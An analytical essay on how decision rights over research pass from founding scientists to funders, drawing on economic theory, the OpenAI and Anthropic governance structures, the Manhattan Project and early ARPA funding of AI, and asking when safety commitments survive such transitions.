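# How control over AI research passes from research teams to funders, and which safety commitments survive

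## Who decides what is researched, and how that power moves

The people who start a research project usually decide at first what it studies, what it publishes and what it refuses to do. Few of them can fund it alone for long, so they turn to a government, a donor, an investor or a larger company, which then gains some control over those decisions. Founders sometimes give up this control by contract, but often they keep the formal right to decide and lose control in practice. Economists and legal scholars have studied both cases, mostly in ordinary companies and universities, and their work is a good guide to what can happen to a safety commitment when someone else funds the research.

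OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. When it started raising private capital in 2019, it kept the nonprofit's board in charge of the new business and took several steps to shield that board from investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI, announced that it would hire him. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to quit, and investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. Five days after the dismissal the board took Altman back, and three of the four directors who had wanted him gone lost their seats. The board's legal powers had not changed during those five days. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), by the legal scholar Gad Weiss, recounts the episode as a common example of formal control that turned out to mean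 almost nothing.

Besides choosing who runs the company, someone has to decide a project's aims, its budget, whom it hires, what it publishes, which models or products it releases and when, and what customers may do with them. The power to make one of these decisions is a decision right, and different people can easily hold different decision rights. Shareholders in an ordinary corporation vote on mergers and elect the board, but leave nearly everything else to the directors. A laboratory can go on publishing freely for years after an outsider has begun to set its budget. A control transition is an event after which someone other than the founding researchers holds the main decision rights.

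A safety commitment is a stated promise to limit, delay, test or refuse some research or use because of its dangers. It concerns how somebody will use a decision right, most often the right to decide on release, publication or permitted uses. The commitment is therefore only about as reliable as that person's hold on the right.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Formal authority may come from ownership, a contract or a law. In the paper's model, the gap between formal and real authority comes from information.

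In a simple model, a funder and a researcher face several possible projects that they can't tell apart without investigating. At least one is bad enough that neither would choose blindly. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth, and the funder succeeds with probability E and the researcher with probability e. The funder has formal authority, so if she learns what they are worth, she picks her own favourite. If only the researcher learns this, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because it is a better bet for her than guessing. If neither does, no project goes ahead. The researcher's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e.

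Suppose a researcher finds the answer 80% of the time (e = 0.8). A funder who seldom looks closely (E = 0.1) imposes her own choice in 10% of cases and approves the researcher's in 72%, while the other 18% produce no project. If E rises to 0.6, the researcher's choice is approved in only 32% of cases, even though nobody has voted, sued or bought shares.

Even that figure overstates the researcher's influence, because it holds his effort constant. In the model, he works less as his work becomes less likely to count. He stops where the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E) times the benefit he gets from seeing his favourite project chosen. If, say, the total burden grows with the square of effort, the same rise in E cuts his effort, e, from 0.8 to about 0.36, and his choice then prevails only 14% of the time. A funder may therefore prefer not to look too closely, because the control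 she gains reduces the researcher's initiative.

According to Aghion and Tirole, a funder starts looking closely at projects when she has more at stake or when the researcher's favourites tend to suit her badly. She looks less closely when she has too many projects, and approves some she has not studied. Urgency has the same effect, as does having several superiors who must all agree before anyone intervenes. A research group can therefore run its own affairs for years without any right to do so, and lose that freedom once its work is valuable enough to be worth a funder's time.

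The founders could instead ask for formal authority, meaning a right to decide that the funder cannot revoke. Aghion and Tirole expect funders to grant it where the decision matters a lot to the researcher and little to the funder. This is awkward for safety promises such as refusing military customers. The right to refuse costs the funder almost nothing until such a customer appears, then becomes expensive at the only time the founders need it.

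Real authority can come from supplying money or doing the work, as well as from having information. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors won because they could withhold their work and money, regardless of what they knew.

### Why projects leave researchers' hands as a product nears

A second model deals with timing. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, asked when a line of research should pass from scientists who choose their own work to a firm that directs them. Their research line has several stages, and all must succeed before there is anything to sell. At each stage a scientist can do the practical work that might move the project forward, or some alternative that he may find more interesting and that does nothing for the project. The symbols are these:

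- V is the value of the finished product.
- p is the chance that practical work succeeds at a given stage.
- α is the chance that the scientist would choose the practical work unprompted.
- z is the sum that would make up to him for having to do the work he likes less.
- R is what he could earn in some other occupation.

A university leaves him free, so it can hire him for R. A firm will always put him on the practical work. He expects to dislike that with probability 1 − α, so he asks for R + (1 − α)z. At the last stage the university's expected return is αpV − R, and the firm's is pV − R − (1 − α)z. Direction by a firm pays when (1 − α)pV is greater than the wage premium, (1 − α)z. The factor 1 − α cancels, which leaves a very simple condition: pV > z. (It cancels because direction changes something only when the scientist would have gone the other way. In that case it brings in pV and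 costs z.)

At earlier stages success does not yield V. It yields the chance to try the next stage, which is worth less the more stages remain. Suppose a four-stage project with V = $6 million, p = 0.5, α = 0.6, z = $250,000 and R = $100,000. The university pays $100,000 and the firm $200,000. Working backwards from the product:

| Stage | What success is worth | p times that | Return if scientists choose | Return if a firm directs |
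|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | $6,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $1,700,000 | $2,800,000 |
| 3 | $2,800,000 | $1,400,000 | $740,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 2 | $1,200,000 | $600,000 | $260,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 (first) | $400,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

The third column falls below z only at the first stage, where it is slightly better to leave the scientists alone. From the second stage on, a firm does better by directing them, and its advantage grows with every stage. Aghion and colleagues prove that it is never best to have the firm first and the university afterwards, even if the odds of success differ from stage to stage.

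The paper also combines this model with the earlier one. An owner has to spend effort to learn enough to overrule her scientists, and that effort is more worthwhile when a project is close to success, so firms become more directive as a project matures. The paper mentions Google and 3M, which reportedly let some employees spend a day a week on their own research, as firms that hold back from using their full authority, but nothing binds such firms to keep doing so.

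The handover can also come too early, because a firm will bid for a line of research as soon as it is worth anything to the firm. In the paper's eight-stage example, the ideal handover comes after the third stage and gives a 7.8% chance of a finished product. If a firm takes over after the first stage, as soon as it is willing to buy, the chance is 4.4%, because the firm hires fewer scientists at the higher wage.

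The wage premium also exists outside the model. Aghion and colleagues cite the economist Scott Stern, who compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs and found a pay gap of roughly 20 to 30% in favour of jobs without scientific freedom. They call that significant but perhaps not enormous, and point out that Stern could observe only people willing to consider both kinds of job. A bigger problem for AI is that the model counts wages but leaves out equipment. If no university can afford the computing a project needs, the project will move towards a rich owner long before pV exceeds z.

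Safety work does not fit neatly into the model. If testing makes the product more likely to succeed, the owner wants it too. If it only delays the launch to protect outsiders from some harm, it counts as the alternative strategy. An owner who cares only about V will then direct people away from it, most firmly just before release.

### The decisions no contract foresees

Some founders write a safety promise into their contract with a funder, but the contract may not cover cases they did not foresee. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual rights, which are all the rest. They define ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. In their example, a publisher orders a set number of copies from a printer. If the book sells well and the publisher wants another run that the contract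 does not mention, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

AI companies face many decisions that their founding agreements don't cover. A promise by the founders to test every model before public release leaves open whether the company may use an untested model internally, license it to a government, or let a partner build on it. Whoever holds the residual rights, meaning the right to decide what the contract leaves open, will settle each of these questions, probably years later and for a product that nobody had in mind when the contract was signed.

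Grossman and Hart also conclude that an owner cannot bind herself to intervene only selectively, because residual powers are by definition the ones that nobody could list in advance. This bears on every acquisition, since a buyer who promises to leave a laboratory alone except on important questions still decides which questions are important.

Ownership also affects how people behave before any dispute. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines an owner's power solely as the ability to exclude others from an asset. In its example, a tycoon charters a yacht with a skipper and a chef. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that only this tycoon wants and that is worth 240 to him. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. His share would be 80, less than he would spend, so he doesn't learn the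 cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef splits the 240 only with him and gets 120, so he learns it. People therefore invest in pleasing whoever can exclude them from an asset they need. Researchers who can't work without a particular cluster of AI chips are in the chef's position, so they have reason to do work its owner values even if the owner never gives an order.

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton applied the argument to finance in 1992. In their model, an entrepreneur who has a project but no money, and who cares about more than profit, seeks funding from an investor who cares only about profit. Sometimes the best contract leaves the entrepreneur in control while things go well and transfers control to the investor after a bad signal, much as a lender takes over after a default. Founders who sign such terms may lose control years later without any new agreement.

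This line of theory has a gap when it comes to safety. It generally assumes that the parties can renegotiate once an unforeseen case arises, and will then settle on whatever is best for them jointly. But most of the people a safety commitment protects take no part in that negotiation, so a founder and a funder can agree to drop the commitment and both benefit.

### How pressure reaches an AI start-up

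Start-ups normally hand formal control to investors in expected stages. According to Weiss, the founders begin with every board seat. The lead investor in each large funding round usually gets a seat, until founders and investors have equal numbers, and in the later stages investors may hold a majority. Each issue of new shares dilutes the founders' votes. Investors also tend to hold vetoes over major decisions well before they have a majority of board seats or votes.

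OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, broke with this pattern. Each gave large powers to a mission guardian, a person or body that can put the company's stated mission above its investors' wishes. Weiss doubts that such guardians can protect the mission, because three kinds of people can pressure them without having a vote.

Staged financing can give investors control over what a company researches. They pay in instalments, and a young company that is running out of cash has to come back for the next one. The investors can then ask for a change of strategy, such as an earlier release. It is hard for the company to raise the money elsewhere, because a refusal by its existing investors, who know it best, discourages new ones.

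Large technology firms that partner with AI labs can withhold computing power and data as well as money. They often want something other than a return on their shares, such as early access to the technology or more customers for their cloud services, so a cap on investors' profits does little to restrain them. Microsoft had reportedly committed over $13 billion to OpenAI by 2024 and also supplied its computing power, but Microsoft's only place on the board was as a non-voting observer.

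Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that the company's agreements for computing power over the eleven months to August 2026 came to as much as $517 billion. That figure is the top of an outside estimate, and much of it consists of commitments that run for years, so it is not annual spending. It is still about four thousand times the 2021 round. A company with obligations that large cannot easily fall out with the people who finance them.

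The last group is the founders, or any leader the company cannot replace. Investors in young companies bet largely on people, and a founder who quits could leave them with a company worth little. A founder can threaten to quit over a reckless release or over a delayed one, so this power can serve safety or work against it.

Weiss uses a small calculation to show why even a perfectly motivated guardian may give way. Suppose a safety feature would add 10 to a product's value to society. The company's only investor threatens to let the company close unless it releases the product now, without the feature. Closure is worth 0.

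If the product is worth 5 without the feature, the guardian releases it because 5 is better than nothing, but society would have had 15 without the threat. If the product is worth −5 without the feature, the guardian refuses, the company closes, and society loses the 5 it would have gained from the version with the feature. The threat changes the outcome unless the product would be harmful even with the feature. So the guardians most exposed to pressure are those who think the product is good on balance, which presumably includes most people who would agree to oversee an AI company.

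This calculation is weak because it assumes the investor always carries out its threats. A real investor who closes the company loses its own stake, so it may not follow through, and a guardian who has refused once may face fewer threats afterwards. The pressure also matters less if the company can find other money, so Weiss tells regulators to ask who the company can least do without. His argument is mainly theoretical, and he says that two companies are too small a sample to generalise from.

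He also worries about the competence of outside guardians, who usually know less about the technology than the people they oversee. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have formal authority but a low E, so they will approve most of what insiders bring them.

### Two legal devices

Founders who want to protect a mission often form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others whom the company affects. Anthropic's charter gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Apart from the directors' duties, ordinary corporate law applies. The form is still rare. Weiss cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture investments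 overall.

Public benefit corporation status also does less than its name suggests. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say that it helps shareholders in the long run, and courts seldom second-guess them. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests against others, but this duty leaves them wide discretion, which they may use to put safety second. State attorneys general do not supervise these companies as they supervise charities.

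A special share is a more targeted tool that carries particular voting or veto rights, often with no claim on profits. Hart and Moore had noted that control of an asset and entitlement to its profits usually go together but need not, and a special share deliberately separates them. Anthropic issued a special class of stock to an outside trust, with the right to elect a growing number of directors and eventually most of them. The stock has almost no financial value. It matters who can cancel such a share and how many votes that takes. In Anthropic's case, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

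### When a design has preserved a commitment

A company may still keep its founders' safety promise ten years and several funders later because of its legal design, or simply because the new owners never wanted to break the promise. The same test applies to every case, from the atomic bomb to the AI companies of 2026. A design preserved a commitment only if the commitment was made before control changed hands, the new controller had both a reason and an opportunity to break it, and the commitment either held or could be broken only with serious consequences.

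The condition about dates rules out promises that the new controller made itself, because those are company policy and the people who wrote them can rewrite them. The condition about reason and opportunity rules out promises that nobody has tested. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly say that the power to halt an AI system is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

The condition about cost closely resembles a case in Aghion and Tirole's paper, where a superior can take back a decision she has delegated, but loses something by doing so. She overrules her subordinate only when letting his decision stand would lose her more. Safety commitments should behave the same way. If breaking one would cost an owner $1 billion, it will survive a temptation worth $500 million but not one worth $2 billion. The deterrent may be a financial loss, a long delay, the loss of staff whom the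 company needs, or the need to win over a court or a regulator. A week of bad headlines is hardly a deterrent. Many commitments can only be called untested, because nobody with the power to break them has yet had much reason to.

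## The atomic bomb: from the physicists to the Army and the Atomic Energy Commission, 1939–1954

The American atomic bomb project began with a few university physicists who chose their own experiments and published what they found. By 1943 an Army general ran it, and in 1945 the government used the bomb over the objections of some of the people who had first urged it to build one. The scientists gave up most of their control willingly, one decision at a time, and never got the government to accept any condition on the bomb's use.

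In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the chain reaction might run a power station or, if it was fast enough, set off a bomb.

### An agreement not to publish

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. He patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that a scientist then had no other way to restrict the use of his work. By early 1939 Szilard was at Columbia University in New York, where he tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to keep fission results among themselves.

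Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, answered "Nuts!" He thought a bomb unlikely and publication basic to scientific morality. In March, though, he went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. British physicists and a laboratory in Washington promised support. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which was working on the same question, had not yet agreed.

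Joliot refused to join the secrecy pact. Weart found that Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. His team also feared that it would struggle to raise money for nuclear power if others published first. Columbia then released its own papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Each laboratory had the right to decide what it published, so Joliot's refusal was enough to end the pact.

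Secrecy worked better a year later, when France was falling to the German army. Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that contained the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realise it. Columbia withheld Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so suited a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough of the alternative. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to his committee first, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission.

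In *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, Gosling (2010) credits the block on publication to Vannevar Bush, who was then organising science for the government. Weart's version is probably better, because he worked from the physicists' own letters, which show Breit acting on his own initiative.

This was a real safety commitment, and the physicists made it before they lost control of the work. It lasted through the war, but only because the Army wanted secrecy even more than they did. It therefore doesn't meet the condition that the new controller must have had a reason to break the commitment.

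### From the universities to the Army

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Szilard's help, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, whose first payment was $6,000 in February 1940. The physicists still chose their experiments, and private foundations paid for most of them.

Decisions about money and policy then moved away from the physicists. In June 1940 Roosevelt put Bush in charge of a new National Defense Research Committee. Bush removed the military members from the uranium committee, which must have looked like a gain for science, but he also barred foreign-born scientists from membership, so the refugees who had raised the alarm could not sit on the committee that advised on funding their work. By the end of 1941 broad policy was controlled by Bush, Harvard's president James Conant, the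 Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff. Roosevelt himself would decide whether to go from research to production.

Few working scientists objected, because most thought the government was moving too slowly. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, campaigned for a faster programme. A British report of July 1941 concluded that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, and they knew that fission had been discovered in Germany. On 18 December 1941, eleven days after Pearl Harbor, Conant told the project's leaders that only the bomb's military value justified an all-out effort. The physicist Henry Smyth described the mood as enthusiastic and urgent in the official account of 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

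The Army took over in 1942 because the project now needed factories. Under a division of work that Bush negotiated, the Corps of Engineers took charge of site selection, engineering and procurement, with about $54 million of the next year's budget. Bush's civilian agency, by then called the Office of Scientific Research and Development, kept university research and pilot plants, with about $30 million. By May 1943 it had given up these too. The Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* puts the agency's total atomic spending at $14.6 million, compared with $2.2 billion under the Army.

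Even then the scientists complained mainly about delay. The first officer in charge put off buying a site in Tennessee while they pressed him to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who replaced him in September 1942, moved to buy it within two days.

Control passed from the physicists to the Army as the work came closer to producing a bomb. The model of Aghion and colleagues predicts this timing, but here the reason was that the scientists needed industrial plants that no university could have built. Wages had little to do with it.

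Researchers still had some authority. In November 1942 Groves and the project's scientific committee learned that Arthur Compton, who led the work in Chicago, was building the first reactor under a sports stand in the middle of the city without having told them. They spent several days making sure it was safe, then let him continue. The Chicago scientists had less success keeping control of the production reactors, which Groves gave to the chemical company DuPont to build and run.

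Groves planned to make the scientists at Los Alamos, the new weapons laboratory in New Mexico, commissioned officers. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted to hire the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, who objected to the plan. In *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, Groves and Conant (1943) promised that the laboratory would be civilian at first and that officers would not replace civilians before January 1944. *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* recounts that Bacher joined and immediately submitted his resignation, to take effect on the day the Army militarised the laboratory.

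The Army never militarised the laboratory. It may have found the change unnecessary, but it had a security reason to go ahead, and doing so would have meant losing Bacher, the head of experimental physics. Bacher had bargained before he joined, when his refusal could still hurt the project. He protected a way of working, but the same letter told Oppenheimer to reach goals set by a Military Policy Committee, which consisted of Bush, a general and an admiral, with Conant as Bush's deputy.

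Groves also compartmentalised the project, so that people learned only what their own task required. According to the Nuclear Museum, he alone knew the whole project, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. Oppenheimer won an exception for weekly discussions among senior scientists inside Los Alamos. Compartmentalisation was meant to protect secrets, but it also limited who could argue with whom. Groves knew more than any of the scientists about everything except the physics, so they had little of the authority that comes from information. A chemist in Chicago who doubted that the bomb should be used knew little about the war plans and could not easily ask a colleague in New Mexico.

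### Attempts to regain a say, 1944–1945

Most of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos that December. In a 1985 article he wrote that he left because of this finding, and people often describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on principle.

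The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a more complicated account of why Rotblat left, which comes from his biographer, Andrew Brown. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and Groves did not want people carrying bomb secrets around the world after the war. The head of the British mission also had diplomatic reasons to remove non-Britons from his team, and Brown thinks that Rotblat was pushed out. Rotblat had warned readers that his own article left out personal matters, so his explanation and Brown's may both be partly true. His departure had no visible effect on the project.

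The next challenge came too late to affect the first official advice. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes how Compton took this news to Chicago, where seven scientists led by the physicist James Franck had written a reply by 11 June.

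Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) noted in *The Franck Report* that scientists in other countries knew the basic physics. A rival might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. A bigger stockpile would not then protect American cities from a surprise attack. The country's safety would depend on an international agreement, which required trust, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still held out, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

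They also argued that if an agreement was hopeless, even a demonstration was probably a mistake, because it would start the arms race sooner and shorten the American lead. Their timetable was good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. They were less convincing about Japan. They doubted that the first bombs would be enough to break resistance, and they did not estimate the harm a longer war would do.

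Franck had reportedly joined the project on condition that he could present his views on the bomb's use to someone at the top of the government. Compton partly kept that promise by taking him to Washington, where they left the report for the Secretary of War. Franck had a way to submit his views, but no one was obliged to act on them.

Five days later a panel of four senior scientists, Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi, gave the Interim Committee the opposite advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, they reported that their colleagues disagreed, but they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in the matter and no special competence to solve political or military problems. They also wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about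 the bomb before using it and to invite those countries' suggestions. The government followed the advice that agreed with its existing plans and mostly ignored the rest. Truman, who had become President in April, told Stalin only in passing that he had a powerful new weapon.

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to poll its scientists. Each chose one of five options and put its number in an envelope. Daniels counted 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he had tried to reach (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*).

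| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the most effective military way to bring a quick surrender at the least cost in American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
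| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

About 83% chose a form of demonstration, but 87% chose an option that allowed full military use, either at once or if Japan refused to surrender. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest, since it could mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base. Most voters wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use, which it did not get before Hiroshima. We can't tell from the poll how many would have objected to a first attack on a military target.

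Szilard meanwhile tried to reach the President directly. In his first petition, dated 3 July and reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it, and he softened it to attract more. In the revised version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he asked that the country not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, he wanted Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people signed this version on 17 July, including an assistant director of the laboratory, the physicist Eugene Wigner and eleven junior chemists and physicists.

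At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller considered helping with the petition but did not. He later told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. The petition went from Compton to Groves's deputy and then to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves and the military made every effort to keep it from Truman. Truman never saw it, and it ended up in a War Department file with two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", many with the dates they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used these lists for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven.

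Szilard and Franck wanted political leaders to decide with the relevant facts in front of them, and Szilard addressed his petition to President Truman, the one official with clear authority to do so. It is hard to argue that the physicists should have had a veto, since nobody had elected them, but the usual checks on the President were missing. The public and most of Congress did not know that the bomb existed, and Truman learned the details only after Roosevelt's death. Gosling calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it freed the project from normal peacetime politics. Anyone who defends Groves on democratic grounds has to explain why that freedom was an advantage, and why he kept the petition from Truman.

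The scientists' disagreements are a bigger problem for their case. Two groups from the same project gave opposite advice within a week, so giving scientists a veto would have required a rule about whose opinion counted. Without one, officials chose whom to consult.

The physicists also had no earlier promise to invoke. Franck and colleagues wrote that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly, but nobody had made the German threat a condition of the work in 1939 or 1942, when the government still needed the physicists' help to begin. By July 1945 Chicago had finished most of its part of the work, and a threat to stop would have hindered Groves very little. The case therefore fails the test's first condition, and it is better evidence of what happens when researchers set no terms than of how well terms hold.

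### What civilian control changed

After the war the scientists could speak in public, and they had more success. The May–Johnson bill of October 1945, which the War Department had drafted, proposed a part-time commission whose chief administrator could be a serving officer. The bill limited the President's power to dismiss commissioners and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it, but many younger scientists formed associations and went to Washington to fight it. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they feared that military regulation would signal to the world that the United States saw atomic energy as a weapon to guard.

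Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December that proposed a full-time civilian commission. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then strengthened the military's supporters in Congress, who added a committee of officers that the commission had to consult and that could appeal its decisions. Truman signed the amended bill on 1 August 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members, took over the Army's laboratories, factories and weapons on 1 January 1947.

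The change gave scientists a legal place in government for the first time, through a nine-member General Advisory Committee appointed by the President, but it did not give them control. The President decided how many weapons the country would make and when the armed forces would receive them. The law also made nearly all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. According to Wellerstein, the first commissioners tried repeatedly to rethink the secrecy rules but failed, especially after the first Soviet test and the unmasking of the spy Klaus Fuchs. Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, complained in a 1948 letter that the Commission was reluctant to do anything that might offend the most conservative members of Congress or the armed forces. Hewlett and Duncan quote the letter in *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history.

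Shortly before the handover, Groves wrote to the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, that he had cleared some people despite doubts about their loyalty, generally because the project needed their knowledge. He now saw no reason why the Commission could not remove them. Wellerstein reads the letter mainly as an attempt to shift blame. The letter also suggests that dissenters' positions had depended heavily on their being hard to replace.

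### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

The Soviet test of August 1949 led Teller, Lawrence and others to call for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would get its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight opposed the programme.

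The committee opposed developing the hydrogen bomb partly for technical reasons, because nobody had a workable design and the effort would use reactor capacity needed for ordinary atomic bombs, which the committee wanted more of. It also had moral reasons. Six members thought the United States should never build such a weapon, because it could be used only to destroy whole populations. Fermi and Rabi proposed asking other nations to join the United States in pledging not to develop it. Three of the five commissioners agreed with the committee that the country should not go ahead.

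Truman asked the Secretaries of State and Defense and Lilienthal to review the question, and on 31 January 1950 he told the Commission to proceed. Fermi himself went back to Los Alamos that summer to work on the calculations. The sceptics turned out to be right about the existing design, but in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, and the United States tested it in November 1952.

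The law guaranteed the committee the access that Szilard had lacked in 1945, and its objections reached the White House. Truman, an elected President, heard them and decided otherwise, as the law entitled him to do. Most of the complaint that the 1945 decisions were undemocratic therefore does not apply here. The arrangement was still a weak safeguard, because Truman needed nobody's consent and faced no penalty for refusing the advice.

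The government could even withdraw a scientist's access to secrets. Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with a security clearance. In November 1953 a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower had him cut off from secret information, and the Commission drew up charges covering his old left-wing associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in April and May 1954, a three-man board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract ran out. Smyth, by then a commissioner, cast the dissenting vote.

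The board's majority found Oppenheimer's conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Commission's majority said it did not rely on that conduct and cited his character and associations instead, including lies he admitted telling security officers in 1943. His unwelcome advice therefore does not fully explain why he lost his clearance, but other advisers could see that their own advice might one day appear in a list of charges. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy vacated the decision because the process had been unfair. The government owned the secrets in Hart and Moore's sense because it could deny people access to them, and an adviser without access had little to offer.

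### Where the comparison with AI fails

By 1942 only the government could pay for the atomic project, and it was also the only customer. AI companies raise private money from several sources and sell to the public, so investors and large customers can take control of their decisions without state involvement. Recent proposals for state ownership of AI companies would make the two cases more alike. Unlike physicists who disliked Groves's policy, AI researchers can often take their work to a competitor, which is one reason OpenAI's staff had so much influence in November 2023. One government also decided once whether to use the first bomb, whereas an AI company makes release decisions repeatedly, and each one tests whether it will keep its promises.

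The spring of 1939 resembles AI research in some ways more closely than 1945 does. Several independent laboratories were working on the same problem, each with its own reasons to publish first, and a pact that most of them supported collapsed when one team declined to join.

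## Government funders and early AI research, 1962–1993

The US government owned its atomic laboratories but never the university laboratories where most American AI research developed. A small office in the Defense Department funded the university work. For about ten years it let researchers choose their own problems, then took back much of that choice by changing what they had to promise to get their next grant.

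### Large grants with few conditions

The first funding for AI was private and small. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two researchers from industry asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and it gave them $7,500. McCarthy and Minsky then started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) through a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), they got a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch machine, and in return helped supervise six graduate students.

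In 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) opened an office for computing research under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had taught at MIT. That November he suggested to Robert Fano, an MIT professor, that the office could fund a project to bring together the university's computing researchers. This became Project MAC, which began in 1963 and cost about $2.3 million a year. Roughly a third of the money went to AI, so the AI group received about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant every year, with few specific objectives attached. The economist Kenneth Flamm, quoted in C2 Wiki's *Mit Project Mac*, put the project's peak funding at $4.3 million in 1969. ARPA also supported AI at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and Stanford University, and later at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), while other universities received much less.

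Licklider justified the spending by arguing that the armed forces would need AI for command and control. He then defined the field so broadly that theorem proving, language and robots all qualified. Allen Newell, who led the work at Carnegie, recalled that ARPA had built up the field "in whatever fashion we thought best".

ARPA had formal authority because it could refuse to renew any grant. The researchers had real authority, mainly because ARPA's managers knew the subject well and would probably have chosen much the same projects themselves. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) traces Licklider's career from MIT to ARPA, back to MIT to direct Project MAC from 1967 to 1970, and to ARPA again in 1974. By custom, each head of ARPA's IPTO chose his own successor.

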